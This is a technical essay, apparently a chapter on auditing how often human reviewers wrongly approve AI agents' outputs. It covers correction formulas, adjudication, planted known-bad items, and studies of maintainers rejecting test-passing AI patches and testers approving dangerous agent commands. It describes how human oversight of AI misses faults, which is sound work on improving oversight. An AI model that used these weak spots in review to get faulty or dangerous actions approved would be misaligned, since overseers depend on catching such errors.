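A second review by a peer with the same job and training as the original reviewer shows how consistent the reviewers are. Some disagreement is normal even between careful people. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (2012), Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues gave 72 examiners 25 pairs of prints that they had judged seven months earlier, without telling them that the pairs were repeats. The examiners repeated 89.1% of their decisions that two prints matched and 90.1% of their decisions that they did not. They were less consistent on pairs they considered difficult.

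Peers can also agree because they share a bad habit. If everyone on a team approves database changes without reading them, a peer audit will find almost no mistakes. The company that ran the 2023 bullet test accepted "inconclusive" as correct because it was the most common answer, even though the bullets came from different guns.

A strict reviewer checks whether an output meets the written standard, which is the right check for measuring leniency. But the check is only as useful as the standard. If the standard requires only that code pass its tests and leave unrelated files alone, a strict reviewer would have to accept code that does both but solves the wrong problem.

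A domain expert can judge whether the work is good. For example, a database engineer may notice that a change will fail under heavy use even though the written standard doesn't cover this. But experts may also reject work for reasons that nobody gave the original reviewer, which would make that reviewer look lenient. Auditors can avoid this by asking experts separately whether the output meets the written standard and whether they would accept it.

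Testing candidates on items with known answers is a better way to choose experts than checking credentials, which are unreliable. Pacheco and colleagues found nearly the same rate of false matches among certified and uncertified examiners, although more experienced examiners made fewer.

Even a qualified second reviewer raises false alarms. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 Dutch mammograms. Blinded second readers recalled 612 women whom the first readers had not. Of these recalls, 82 led to the discovery of a cancer and 530 did not. Many false alarms may be acceptable in screening for the sake of finding a cancer early, but auditors who counted every objection from a second reviewer as a mistaken approval would greatly overestimate φ.

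A developer who wants to know whether reviewers follow the rules should use strict reviewers, while one who wants rewards to reflect actual quality needs experts. If experts are expensive, they can judge the high-risk items and a random sample of the rest.

### The written standard and the review form

The written standard should state:

- what the output must do, in terms that a re-reviewer can check
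- which faults require rejection on their own, and which minor faults are acceptable
- how to judge an output that does only part of the task
- when "cannot tell" is the right answer
- the dates on which each version of the standard applied, so that re-reviewers use the one in force at the original decision.

A few examples of borderline work, with the correct verdicts and the reasons for them, help re-reviewers apply the rules the same way.

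The review form should ask for:

- a verdict of good, bad or cannot tell
- the rule that a bad output broke, and where it broke it
- the re-reviewer's confidence in the verdict
- any missing evidence
- whether the re-reviewer recognized the item
- a guess at the first verdict, and the reason for the guess.

The form should lock the verdict before it asks for the guess, and the software should record the time spent.

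Re-reviewers need to understand the "cannot tell" option. In the bullet test, one examiner wrongly believed that the laboratory no longer allowed inconclusive answers and guessed instead. People may also use the option to avoid making a mistake. Undark (2026) reports that firearms examiners appear to give more inconclusive answers when they know they are being tested.

Auditors should report inconclusive answers separately, because leaving them out can change the result considerably. Nearly half of the answers about the three similar bullets were inconclusive, and excluding them raises the rate of false matches from 19.2% to more than a third. If many items in an approval audit are marked "cannot tell", the auditors should find the missing evidence or send the items to an expert.

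### Checking that the blinding worked

Removing names and verdicts does not help if the re-reviewer remembers the item, which is likely in small teams. At a company like Bashi AI, with three engineers, the re-reviewer may have discussed the change with the person who approved it. Auditors can use someone from another team or choose older items, if the original evidence still exists.

A model's style can also identify it. One model may write unusually long comments or always end with the same kind of summary. Rewriting the output would hide the style but could add or remove faults, so auditors should usually leave the output unchanged. They can ask re-reviewers to guess which model wrote it and check whether those who guess correctly give different verdicts from the others.

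Asking re-reviewers to guess the first verdict tests for other leaks, but the share of correct guesses is misleading by itself. Two competent reviewers usually agree, so a re-reviewer who always guesses that the first verdict matched their own will often be right without any hint of it. Auditors should instead compare guesses with first verdicts separately for the items the re-reviewer approved and the items they rejected.

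Suppose re-reviewers reject 120 items and guess the first verdict on each. The original reviewers had approved 40 of these items and rejected 80. If the guesses are unrelated to the first verdict, re-reviewers should guess "approved" at about the same rate in both groups, perhaps for 10 of the 40 and 20 of the 80. If they guess "approved" for 28 of the 40 but still only 20 of the 80, they have some information about the first verdict.

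Even without a leak, a re-reviewer who finds a subtle fault in polished work may reasonably guess that the first reviewer missed it. The reason the re-reviewer gives on the form helps auditors distinguish such a guess from a memory of the item or a merge notice they forgot to remove. If a re-reviewer reports a leak, the auditors should remove the clue and give the item to someone who has not seen it.

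## Measuring the strict reviewer's own errors

Some of a re-reviewer's rejections are false alarms, like those of the second readers in Dutch breast screening, so auditors have to allow for them when they estimate φ. Most approved outputs are good, so even a re-reviewer who seldom rejects good work will do it many times in an audit.

### Correcting for an imperfect re-reviewer

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how many people have a disease. Rogan and Gladen published the standard correction in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). In an approval audit, the re-reviewer takes the place of the test and a rejection counts as a positive result, so the correction becomes:

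φ = (share rejected − false-rejection rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-rejection rate)

The share rejected is the fraction of audited approvals that the re-reviewer rejects. The other two numbers describe the re-reviewer's own errors. The false-rejection rate is β, and the catch rate, the fraction of bad items that the re-reviewer rejects, is 1 − α.

Suppose re-reviewers catch 90% of bad items and wrongly reject 10% of good ones. If they reject 20% of 2,000 approvals, the formula gives φ = (0.20 − 0.10) ÷ (0.90 − 0.10) = 12.5%. The table shows the numbers behind this calculation.

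| | Bad outputs | Good outputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-reviewer rejects | 225 | 175 | 400 |
| Re-reviewer accepts | 25 | 1,575 | 1,600 |
| Total | 250 | 1,750 | 2,000 |

Nearly half of the 400 rejections were of good outputs.

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) derives the formula from the two sources of rejections. The share rejected equals the catch rate × φ plus the false-rejection rate × (1 − φ). Solving for φ gives the correction, whose denominator is the re-reviewer's own signal strength, J. If J is 0, the re-reviewer rejects the same share of items however many are bad, so the audit gives no information about φ.

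The estimate of φ depends heavily on the false-rejection rate. If the re-reviewers wrongly reject 20% of good outputs instead of 10%, the estimate falls from 12.5% to zero, because they would have rejected 400 of 2,000 outputs even if all were good. The catch rate matters less here. Lowering it from 90% to 80% raises the estimate only to 14.3%.

With a false-rejection rate of 25%, the formula gives −7.7%, which is impossible. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020) complain in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* that the method often produces negative estimates. Edwards and colleagues explain that a negative estimate means the assumed error rates are incompatible with the observed share of positives. This can happen by chance in a small audit, but in a large one it suggests that the auditors measured the re-reviewers' errors on the wrong kind of item.

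Auditors can estimate the false-rejection rate from the known-good items they mix in to hide the first verdict. If re-reviewers reject 5 of 50 of these items, the rate is about 10%. To estimate the catch rate, auditors also need known-bad items.

The corrected estimate is very uncertain when there are few of these items. Edwards and colleagues describe an HIV survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive. The correction reduced this to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty comes from the separate study that measured the test's accuracy, because it included only 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive. If the researchers had known the test's error rates exactly, the standard error would have been about 1.6 points.

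An audit of 300 approvals has the same weakness. If auditors use 50 known-good and 50 known-bad items to measure the re-reviewers' errors, the standard error of the 12.5% estimate is 5.5 points. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies the Rogan–Gladen correction to AI models that grade other models' answers, and gives a rule for dividing these items more efficiently. For an audit with these error rates, the rule is four good items for every bad one. Using 80 good and 20 bad items reduces the standard error to 4.8 points. This helps because most approvals are good, so an error in the estimated false-rejection rate affects more of them.

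The confidence interval has to account for this uncertainty. According to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, Rogan and Gladen's interval does so but performs poorly because it relies on a normal approximation. Lee and colleagues compute an adjusted interval by adding one imaginary correct verdict and one imaginary error to each group of calibration items. In their simulations, this interval contained the true value about 95% of the time, while an ordinary interval around the uncorrected score almost never did.

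The known items don't need to contain the same proportion of bad work as the log. Lee and colleagues held the share of correct answers at 50% in their test data and varied it from 25% to 75% in their calibration data, and the correction stayed accurate. But the correction does require the judge to make errors at the same rates on both sets. If the known-good items are simple, re-reviewers might wrongly reject 5% of them but 15% of good outputs from the log. The auditors would then report a φ of 17.6% when the correct figure was 6.7%.

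Experts who are available to check the re-reviewers could instead judge the approvals themselves, which would be a better use of their time in the example above. By Lee and colleagues' formulas, if φ is 12.5% and the re-reviewers have a 10% rate of each kind of error, an expert-only estimate has a lower variance than a corrected estimate based on the same number of expert verdicts, even with unlimited re-reviews. This comparison treats the experts' verdicts as the truth, as Lee and colleagues treat all their human labels, but there is less reason to assume that when auditing human approvals.

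### METR's test with patches that projects had already merged

In a study published in March 2026, METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, tested how often code reviewers reject work that others had accepted. The study used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that runs automated tests on AI agents' solutions to real problems from open-source projects.

METR recruited four active maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project. Two worked on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest, all Python projects. They reviewed 296 pull requests written by AI agents built on five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR did not tell them who or what had written each pull request. They accepted each one or requested changes, gave a main reason for any rejection, and estimated how far each had progressed towards being acceptable.

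METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written patches that the projects had originally merged to solve these problems. The maintainers knew that some of the pull requests came from people, but not which ones. They accepted 32 of the 47 patches (68%) and requested changes to the other 15.

METR treated the 68% as a measure of noise in the maintainers' decisions and adjusted the agents' results for it. It still found that maintainers would not merge about half of the AI pull requests that passed the benchmark's tests. The agents' average score was 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged the work than when the automated tests did. Some of the rejected code was merely untidy or ignored the project's conventions, but some broke other code or did not solve the problem.

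METR does not claim that the agents were incapable of acceptable work. Each agent had one attempt, while human developers usually revise their code after feedback. The maintainers also saw several solutions to the same problem, which could have changed their standards, but METR found no sign of this.

### Early leniency or strict re-review

One explanation for the 15 rejections is that the people who originally merged the patches were lenient. If the four maintainers were right every time, φ among these merges was 32%.

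The other explanation is that the re-review was too strict or lacked the necessary evidence. Projects normally run automated tests and style checks on each proposed change, but METR could not keep these running on old versions of the code. It told the maintainers that the patches had passed an automated grader and asked them to do their best without the usual tools. The projects' standards may also have risen since the original merges. The decisions were hypothetical too, so requesting another revision delayed nobody's work.

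Other features of the study could have made the maintainers more generous. They may have recognized code that was already in their own projects, and METR asked them to ignore the usual requirement that a change include tests.

The progress ratings suggest that many of the rejections were over small matters. On average, the maintainers rated the 47 patches as 90% of the way to acceptable work, and they rated about 85% of the patches at 80% or higher. That leaves about seven patches below 80%, so at least about half of the 15 rejected patches must have been close to acceptable. Differences in taste would explain this better than careless merging would. But a strict reviewer would be right to reject a nearly finished patch if the project's written standard requires the missing part. METR asked the maintainers to review as they normally would, so its results don't establish how many of the 15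 patches broke a rule that applied when the project merged them.

### What dividing by 68% assumes

METR adjusts for noise by dividing each agent's acceptance rate by 0.68. If maintainers accept 34% of an agent's work, the adjusted score is 50%.

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction with a catch rate of 100%. Maintainers accepted 34% of patches and rejected 66%. If they reject every bad patch and 32% of good ones, the share of bad patches is (0.66 − 0.32) ÷ (1 − 0.32), or 50%, so the other 50% are good. Dividing the acceptance rate by 0.68 gives the same answer, because every accepted patch is then good and the accepted patches are 68% of all good ones.

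Maintainers probably accept some bad patches. If they accept 10% of them, the same 34% acceptance rate implies that only 41% of the agent's patches are good. METR has no estimate of how often maintainers accept bad patches, because it had no known bad patches that had passed the tests.

The division also assumes that all 47 human patches were good. If five were bad and the maintainers rejected all five, they accepted 32 of 42 good patches, or 76%. The agent's adjusted score would then be 45% instead of 50%. Both errors make METR's adjusted scores too high. If maintainers accepted some human patches because they recognized them, the adjusted scores would be too low, since maintainers would accept fewer than 68% of equally good patches they had never seen.

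Chance adds further uncertainty because the sample has only 47 patches. A 95% confidence interval for the 68% runs from about 54% to 80%, so an agent with a 34% acceptance rate could have an adjusted score anywhere from 43% to 63%, even if METR knew the 34% exactly. METR states that its published intervals don't include this uncertainty. Its main finding still holds, because applying the same range to METR's averages gives a gap of roughly 15 to 29 points between the automated tests and the maintainers.

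### Adjudication, and why agreements need checking too

When two verdicts conflict, auditors can ask an adjudicator (a third reviewer or a panel) to decide which is right. The adjudicator should not know who gave which verdict. Panel members should each record a verdict before discussing the item, so that the first to speak doesn't sway the rest.

The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) accepts that an expert panel can construct a standard where none exists. It advises doing this independently of the new test's results, and ideally before anyone collects samples. A panel for an approval audit should likewise agree on its criteria before it sees the disputed outputs. Otherwise it may adjust the criteria to suit a reviewer whose work it already respects.

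Sending only the disagreements to an adjudicator saves money, but it underestimates φ. In the earlier example, re-reviewers rejected 400 of 2,000 approvals. A perfect adjudicator who examined those 400 would confirm that 225 were bad, which gives a φ of 11.3%. The true figure is 12.5%, because both reviewers had accepted another 25 bad outputs that the adjudicator never saw. If the re-reviewers had caught only 60% of the bad outputs, the same procedure would give 7.5%.

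Giving the adjudicator a random sample of the agreements as well fixes this. If the adjudicator checks 320 of the 1,600 outputs that both reviewers accepted, about 5 should be bad. Each of these has a sampling weight of 5, so together they represent the missing 25.

In an FDA example with 220 patients, a new test and an older one agree on 211, or 95.9%. A perfect third test shows that the new test is right in eight of the nine disagreements. Correcting the older test's results accordingly raises agreement to 219 patients, or 99.5%, and makes it appear that the new test detected 45 of 46 cases of the disease, or 98%. But both tests are wrong about seven of the patients they originally agreed on, six of whom have the disease. The new test actually detected 44 of 51 cases, or 86%.

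The procedure can only turn disagreements into agreements, so even a coin flip in place of the third test would raise the level of agreement, as the FDA points out.

Researchers had good reason to recheck disagreements. Green, Black and Johnson explain that a new test may detect infections that the reference test misses, and the comparison then counts those correct results as errors. Auditors can make the same mistake with a careful re-reviewer if they treat the original verdict as the truth. But they also need to recheck some of the agreements. The FDA knows of no valid way to estimate a test's error rates from the disagreements alone, even when the test used to recheck them is perfect. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999) likewise recommend testing at least some of the cases where the first two results agree.

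If auditors can check only the disagreements, they can report the results of those checks without changing any labels. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* does this for a new respiratory infection test. The researchers ran a third test on 86 disagreements, and it agreed with the new test in 55 and the comparison test in 31. They published those numbers but did not reclassify any result, because the third test could be wrong too.

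### A second look at 84 disputed labels

The AI safety organization FAR.AI rechecked some of its own human labels for *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, July 2026). The report tested how easily people could jailbreak AI models, meaning trick them into helping with dangerous requests they should refuse. An automated evaluator decided whether each attempt had succeeded. To check how reliable the evaluator was, five members of FAR.AI's red team, who specialize in such attacks, labeled 600 responses by hand.

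The evaluator and the human labels disagreed on 84 responses. In 74 of these, the person had marked the response as a successful jailbreak and the evaluator had not, and in the other 10 it was the reverse. Reviewers then labeled all 84 again, seeing only the request and the response. They changed 16 of the 74 human labels and 2 of the 10, so they agreed with the evaluator on about a fifth of its apparent errors.

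These changes made the evaluator look better. The share of real jailbreaks that it missed fell from 28.5% to 23.6%, and the share of unsuccessful attempts that it wrongly flagged fell from 2.9% to 2.3%. But Timm and colleagues did not recheck the 516 responses on which the evaluator and the labeler had agreed, including 330 that both had marked as unsuccessful. If just 17 of those 330 were really jailbreaks, the evaluator's miss rate would return to 28.5%.

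The 18 changed labels out of 84 also can't serve as the labelers' overall error rate, because disputed items are more likely to be mislabeled than the rest. A random sample gives a better estimate. Timm and colleagues had a second person label a fifth of the 600 responses and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.80, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The labelers therefore applied the criteria consistently, but they could still have shared a mistaken idea of what counts as a jailbreak.

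### Estimating errors without a gold label

Auditors sometimes have no verdict they can treat as correct. Walter and Irwig warn that assuming a senior clinician is always right biases the error rates estimated for everyone else. If auditors make the same assumption about their most senior reviewer, they will record a false rejection whenever a junior reviewer correctly rejects an output that the senior one approved.

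Auditors can have a reviewer judge some items twice without the reviewer knowing. A reviewer who gives different verdicts on 15% of the repeated items must be wrong at least once on each of those, so auditors can find some errors without gold labels. This method misses errors that the reviewer makes both times, so it would find none by someone who approves everything by habit.

Several reviewers can provide more information. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each person's error rates when nobody knows the true answers. Their subject was medical records, but the method also works for approvals and rejections:

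1. Take the majority verdict on each item as a provisional answer.
2. Use these answers to estimate the share of bad items and each reviewer's α and β.
3. Use those estimates to recalculate the probability that each item is bad, giving more weight to reviewers who seem more accurate.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

The method normally needs at least three reviewers. Two reviewers can give four combinations of verdicts on an item, and since the shares of the four must add up to 100%, only three of the shares are independent. That is too few to estimate five unknowns, which are two error rates for each reviewer and the share of bad items. Three reviewers give seven independent shares for seven unknowns. The original reviewer can be one of the three, but only if the sample includes rejections. In a sample of only approvals, the original verdict is always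 the same, so it carries no information.

The standard version of the model assumes that, among items of the same true quality, one reviewer's error doesn't make another's more or less likely. It also assumes that reviewers are right more often than chance. Without this second assumption, the same verdicts would fit equally well if every good item were bad, every bad item were good, and the reviewers were usually wrong.

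Human reviewers can easily break the first assumption. For example, three reviewers might judge 1,000 outputs, of which 800 are good, 100 are plainly broken and 100 are bad but polished. If they all approve the good and polished outputs and reject the broken ones, they never disagree. Fitting the model would then produce estimates of zero error for every reviewer and 10% bad outputs, when 20% are bad and each reviewer has an α of 50%. Adding more reviewers of the same kind would not correct these estimates but would make them look more certain.

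Statisticians can build models that allow for shared mistakes, but the verdicts alone may not show which model is right. The FDA warns that different models can fit the same data equally well and still give very different estimates of the error rates, and it recommends reporting the results from several. In this example, a few polished outputs that auditors already know to be bad would reveal the shared mistake, because all three reviewers would approve them.

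## Planting items whose correct verdict is known

If auditors plant 40 bad outputs in reviewers' queues and the reviewers approve 26, α is 26/40, or 65%. Each approval is an error because the auditors knew beforehand that the output was bad. But 65% is the error rate on the bad outputs the auditors chose to plant, and the rate on real work may be higher or lower.

### Building the items

Auditors can reuse real outputs that earlier checks confirmed to be bad, or put a fault into a good output. OpenAI used the second method in 2024 for CriticGPT, a model that critiques code to help human trainers spot mistakes. Schwaiger's *AI is better at fixing itself than with human help* describes how trainers put bugs into code written by ChatGPT, then wrote sample feedback as if they had caught the bugs themselves. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that people who reviewed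 code with CriticGPT's help outperformed people without it 60% of the time.

OpenAI also tested CriticGPT on bugs that ChatGPT had made on its own, and trainers preferred CriticGPT's feedback to ChatGPT's in 63% of cases. Without such a test, a good score might only mean that the model had learned what inserted bugs look like, which human reviewers can also learn.

An inserted fault may also be harmless, for example if it sits in code that never runs, so a second person should confirm that the finished item breaks the written standard. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) took similar care when they slipped 100 old mammograms into the ordinary work of a hospital's breast screening service. Biopsies had confirmed the 50 cancers, and the 50 normal mammograms came from women who showed no sign of cancer for at least two more years.

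Radiologists had originally missed some of the 50 cancers, which screening found a year or two later. Auditors can likewise reuse bad outputs that someone once approved, but they need to mix them with bad outputs that reviewers rejected. The estimate of α would be too high if reviewers had approved every planted item before, and too low if they had rejected every one.

*EduPanel* (2026) shows how much the choice of items can change the result. Experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and caught 29% of planted errors when the rating was two points off, 41% at three points and 55% at four. α therefore ranges from 71% for two-point errors to 45% for four-point errors, and the overall α of 56% depends on the mix of sizes that the researchers planted.

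The kind of fault planted also matters. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on 100 errors planted in ten research papers, and every system struggled with errors of omission. The study sampled evenly from its categories of error, although some may be much more common than others in real papers, and it includes the caveat that its errors may not resemble natural ones. Auditors who create items by adding faults will tend to neglect omissions, such as a login check that the agent never wrote. The best guide to the right mix is a random re-review of real outputs. If a third of the bad outputs it finds leave something out, a third of the planted ones should too.

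### Inserting them without doing harm

A planted item has to look as if it belongs in the queue. Evans and colleagues gave each mammogram a fictitious name, date of birth and identification number, and no radiologist reported recognizing one as out of place. A planted code change likewise needs a plausible author, date and history, and should fit the task, since a command that deletes a database will stand out in a session about a website's fonts.

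Approving a planted item must have no effect. In its study of permission prompts, Anthropic changed only the text that people saw, so approval never ran the dangerous command. Evans and colleagues blocked their cases from any official interpretation. The software must prevent a planted code change from being merged, whatever the reviewer decides.

Auditors must also keep the planted items out of the training data. If a reviewer approves a planted bad output, the log records a 1, and training on it would reward the fault. Training on a rejection can also penalize the agent for something it never proposed, as when the auditors replace its harmless command with a dangerous one and the reviewer rejects it.

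The audit should record the reviewer's actual decision, because that decision becomes the reward. Asking reviewers afterwards whether an item looked wrong could give a different answer. In *EduPanel*, the experts agreed less with planted errors than with correct ratings, but they revised their own ratings only slightly more often for the planted errors (21% of the time) than for the correct ratings (17%).

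It also helps to ask reviewers what was wrong with an item they rejected, much as the radiologists had to mark where they saw a lesion. A reviewer who rejects planted code over a variable name gives the right label by luck. The rejection still counts when auditors calculate α, even though the reviewer might have approved a tidier version of the same code.

Reviewers should know in general terms that their queue may contain test items. The 14 radiologists gave written consent, and found out about a planted case only if they tried to file a final abnormal report on it. Reviewers of AI outputs who reject a planted item and are about to raise an alarm also need to be told that it was planted. Otherwise, auditors can wait to reveal planted items until the end of the round, when they show reviewers what they missed, because anyone who has just learned of one planted item will watch for the next.

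### Anthropic's planted-command study

Anthropic's August 2026 study used one planted item per person. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behavior mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

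The command was caught by 143 testers (13.6%), which makes α 86.4%. With so many testers, chance would move the catch rate by about two percentage points in either direction. Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. Testers caught 6 that the classifier had allowed.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits the survey by Salerno and colleagues, in which a third of respondents said they had become less careful over time. Late approvals like these would carry almost no information if used as rewards, because J equals the catch rate minus β and so could be at most about 0.05 after 50 prompts.

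The early and late figures come from different people, however, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. Anthropic does not explain how the vendor chose when to show it, or say how many testers had reached 50 prompts by then. People who rush through prompts reach 50 sooner, so the late group may have been less careful from the start. To rule this out, auditors could choose the position at random before each session and compare only people whose sessions ran past 50 prompts.

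For the same reason, the 13.6% describes the group, not any individual tester. The result would be the same if every tester had a 13.6% chance of catching such a command, or if 13.6% of testers caught every one and the rest caught none. The difference matters to a developer, who could rely on the careful minority in the second case. But the developer can't tell the two cases apart from one verdict per person, because a tester who caught the command may have been lucky.

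The test environment probably affected the result, though in which direction is unclear. Testers had none of their own work at stake, and anyone who assumed the environment was disposable had little reason to refuse even an alarming command. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual. The commands were also blatant, whereas real agents make subtler mistakes that would be harder to catch, so α for those could be even higher.

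Anthropic was promoting its classifier, so it had a commercial interest in a low human score. The blogger Simon Willison says that Cat Wu of Anthropic told him, before the company published its evaluations, that the main risks with the classifier were "far lower than the average human reviewer". Still, the design is simple enough for others to repeat, and the score is so low that testers would look inattentive even if bias had lowered it considerably.

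### Why reviewers miss what is rare

By the time testers had seen 50 harmless prompts, they had also learned that dangerous ones were rare. That could lower their catch rate even if they weren't tired. People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things seldom appear, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. The foundational paper is Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner's *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (2005). Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cite an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%.

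*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. In this literature, making targets rarer can raise the miss rate from 10% to between 30% and 40%. People can still tell targets from everything else about as well as before, but they demand more evidence before they report one. On average, their threshold for reporting a target rose by about 1.8 standard deviations. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies found larger effects than big ones, a common sign of publication bias. The shift was also larger when people learned after each trial whether they had been right, which reviewers of AI outputs seldom do.

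Most of these experiments used images, and approving a command is a different task. If the effect carries over, α rises and β falls as bad outputs become rarer. An improving AI system could then make its reviewers more lenient, even if its remaining mistakes were no harder to spot.

Frequent planting makes reviewers look better than they are. Evans and colleagues spread their 100 mammograms over nine months, which raised the share of cancers among the radiologists' cases only from about 0.3% to about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in a single laboratory session, where half the cases were cancers, and missed only 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six. The radiologists knew that the laboratory session was an experiment, so prevalence was not the only difference. But Evans and colleagues argue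 that motivation, if anything, should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real.

Auditors who filled half of a queue with bad items might make the same mistake and report an α of 12% when it is normally 30%. If the AI system produced 100 bad outputs, they would expect reviewers to approve 12, but the reviewers would approve 30.

Planted items can also change how people label the real ones. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, tested this on DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete for prizes by labeling medical images. The 290 participants looked for cancerous blood cells, which made up 20% of the unlabeled images. A third of the images were test items with known answers, on which participants received feedback. Raising the share of cancerous cells among the test items from 20% to 50% led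 participants to miss fewer cancerous cells among the unlabeled images but raise more false alarms.

With the 20% test items, individuals giving yes-or-no answers missed more than a third of the cancerous cells. Pooling nine people's answers reduced this to 28%. Image-recognition models trained on the pooled labels missed 24%, so they had learned most of the labelers' tendency to miss these cells.

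Some employers plant items to change workers' behavior. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes Threat Image Projection, a system that many countries require in airports. The system adds fictitious weapons to X-ray images of real bags and tells screeners immediately when they have spotted one. Screeners whose monthly score falls below the standard have to take more training.

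Becker and colleagues tested the principle with students who searched for a T or an O among similar letters. Adding 50 planted targets to 150 ordinary searches raised detection of real targets from 68.7% to 74.4%. Students got better at finding the letter that appeared often among the planted items, even without feedback. In a related experiment, they got no better at finding a letter that was never planted. Planting many dangerous deletions might therefore make reviewers better at catching deletions but not leaked passwords. Auditors who planted only deletions would then overestimate how well the same reviewers catch other faults.

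The frequency of each kind of fault may matter more than the overall rate of faults. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analyzed millions of searches from a game. Players found 92% of illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

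Auditors who want to measure ordinary behavior therefore have to plant items infrequently. Suppose a reviewer sees 100 outputs a day, of which one is bad. Planting one bad item for every 500 outputs raises the share of bad ones from 1% to 1.2%, and the reviewer meets a planted item about once a week. Planting one for every ten outputs would produce verdicts much faster, but a tenth of the queue would be bad. At the slower rate, collecting 50 verdicts from that reviewer would take nearly a year, while a team of 20 would provide 50 in less than three weeks, so auditors can estimate a team's error rate much sooner than one person's. The number of verdicts each estimate needs depends on the precision the auditors want.

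### Using planted items with re-review

| | Planted items | Blinded re-review |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the correct verdict | Auditors establish it in advance | A re-reviewer judges the output afterwards |
| What it measures | α and β | φ, and also α and β if the sample includes rejections |
| Main source of error | Items that differ from real work | The re-reviewer's own mistakes |
| Testing a chosen situation, such as the end of a long session | Auditors can plant items there | Auditors need enough logged decisions from it |

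Planted items alone can leave φ almost completely undetermined. Suppose Claude Code users, who approve 97% of permission prompts, reject 13.6% of bad commands, as Anthropic's testers did. If users never reject harmless commands, then 22% of commands are bad (3% / 13.6%) and φ is about 20%. But if they reject 3% of harmless commands, harmless commands alone could account for all the rejections, and φ could be zero. Anthropic did not report how often its testers rejected harmless commands, so we know only that their J is at most 0.136.

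With good estimates of α and β, auditors can calculate φ from the approval rate and compare it with the result of a re-review. In the earlier example, the reviewer's approval rate was 86%, α was 50% and β was 5%. The share of bad outputs is therefore (0.95 − 0.86) ÷ 0.45, or 20%, and φ is 0.50 × 0.20 ÷ 0.86, or 11.6%. If the planted bad items had been too easy and the reviewer had approved only 30% of them, the same calculation would give a φ of 4.8%. The auditors would learn that this figure was too low when a random re-review found 11.6%.

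Errors in re-review can also cause a gap between the two methods. Suppose re-reviewers check all 1,000 of that reviewer's outputs, catch 90% of the bad ones and wrongly reject 10% of the good ones. They will mark 166 approved outputs and 94 rejected ones as bad, which makes α look like 64% (166 of 260) when it is 50%. If the re-reviewers tend to miss the same bad outputs as the original reviewer, α will look too low instead.

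To find the cause, auditors can also put the planted items into the re-reviewers' queue. If re-reviewers approve many of the faulty ones or reject many of the good ones, their verdicts need correcting. If they make few mistakes, the auditors can ask experts to rate how hard each fault was to notice in both the planted items and the real bad outputs, without telling them which were planted.

The auditors can then reweight the results from the planted items. Suppose half of the items had obvious faults and reviewers approved 20% of those, while the other half had subtle faults and reviewers approved 80%. The unweighted average is 50%. If re-review of both approvals and rejections suggests that three-quarters of real bad outputs have subtle faults, the better estimate of α is 0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 80%, or 65%.

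## Estimating the error rates of each reviewer

Planted items measure α and β directly, but a single reviewer may see only one a week. Auditors can also estimate both rates through blinded re-review of decisions already in the log, provided they draw separate random samples of the reviewer's approvals and rejections.

### The formulas

The calculation needs three numbers for each reviewer:

- A, the approval rate, which comes from the whole log
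- φ, the share of audited approvals that are bad
- ν (the Greek letter nu), the share of audited rejections that are good.

Bad approved outputs make up φA of everything the reviewer judged. Rejections make up 1 − A, and a fraction 1 − ν of them are bad. The share of all outputs that are bad is therefore

b = φA + (1 − ν)(1 − A)

and the two error rates are

α = φA ÷ b

β = ν(1 − A) ÷ (1 − b)

The made-up reviewer from the earlier table approved 860 of 1,000 outputs, of which 100 were bad, and rejected 140, of which 40 were good. This gives A = 0.86, φ = 0.116 and ν = 0.286. The share of bad outputs is 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20, so α = 0.10 ÷ 0.20 = 50% and β = 0.04 ÷ 0.80 = 5%, which match the table.

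The factors A and 1 − A act as sampling weights, and leaving them out causes large errors. Suppose the auditors re-review 100 of this reviewer's approvals and 100 rejections, and find that 12 of the approved items and 71 of the rejected items are bad. Dividing 12 by 83 would wrongly put α at 14%, because rejections make up half of the audited items but only 14% of the log. The same mistake would put β at 25%.

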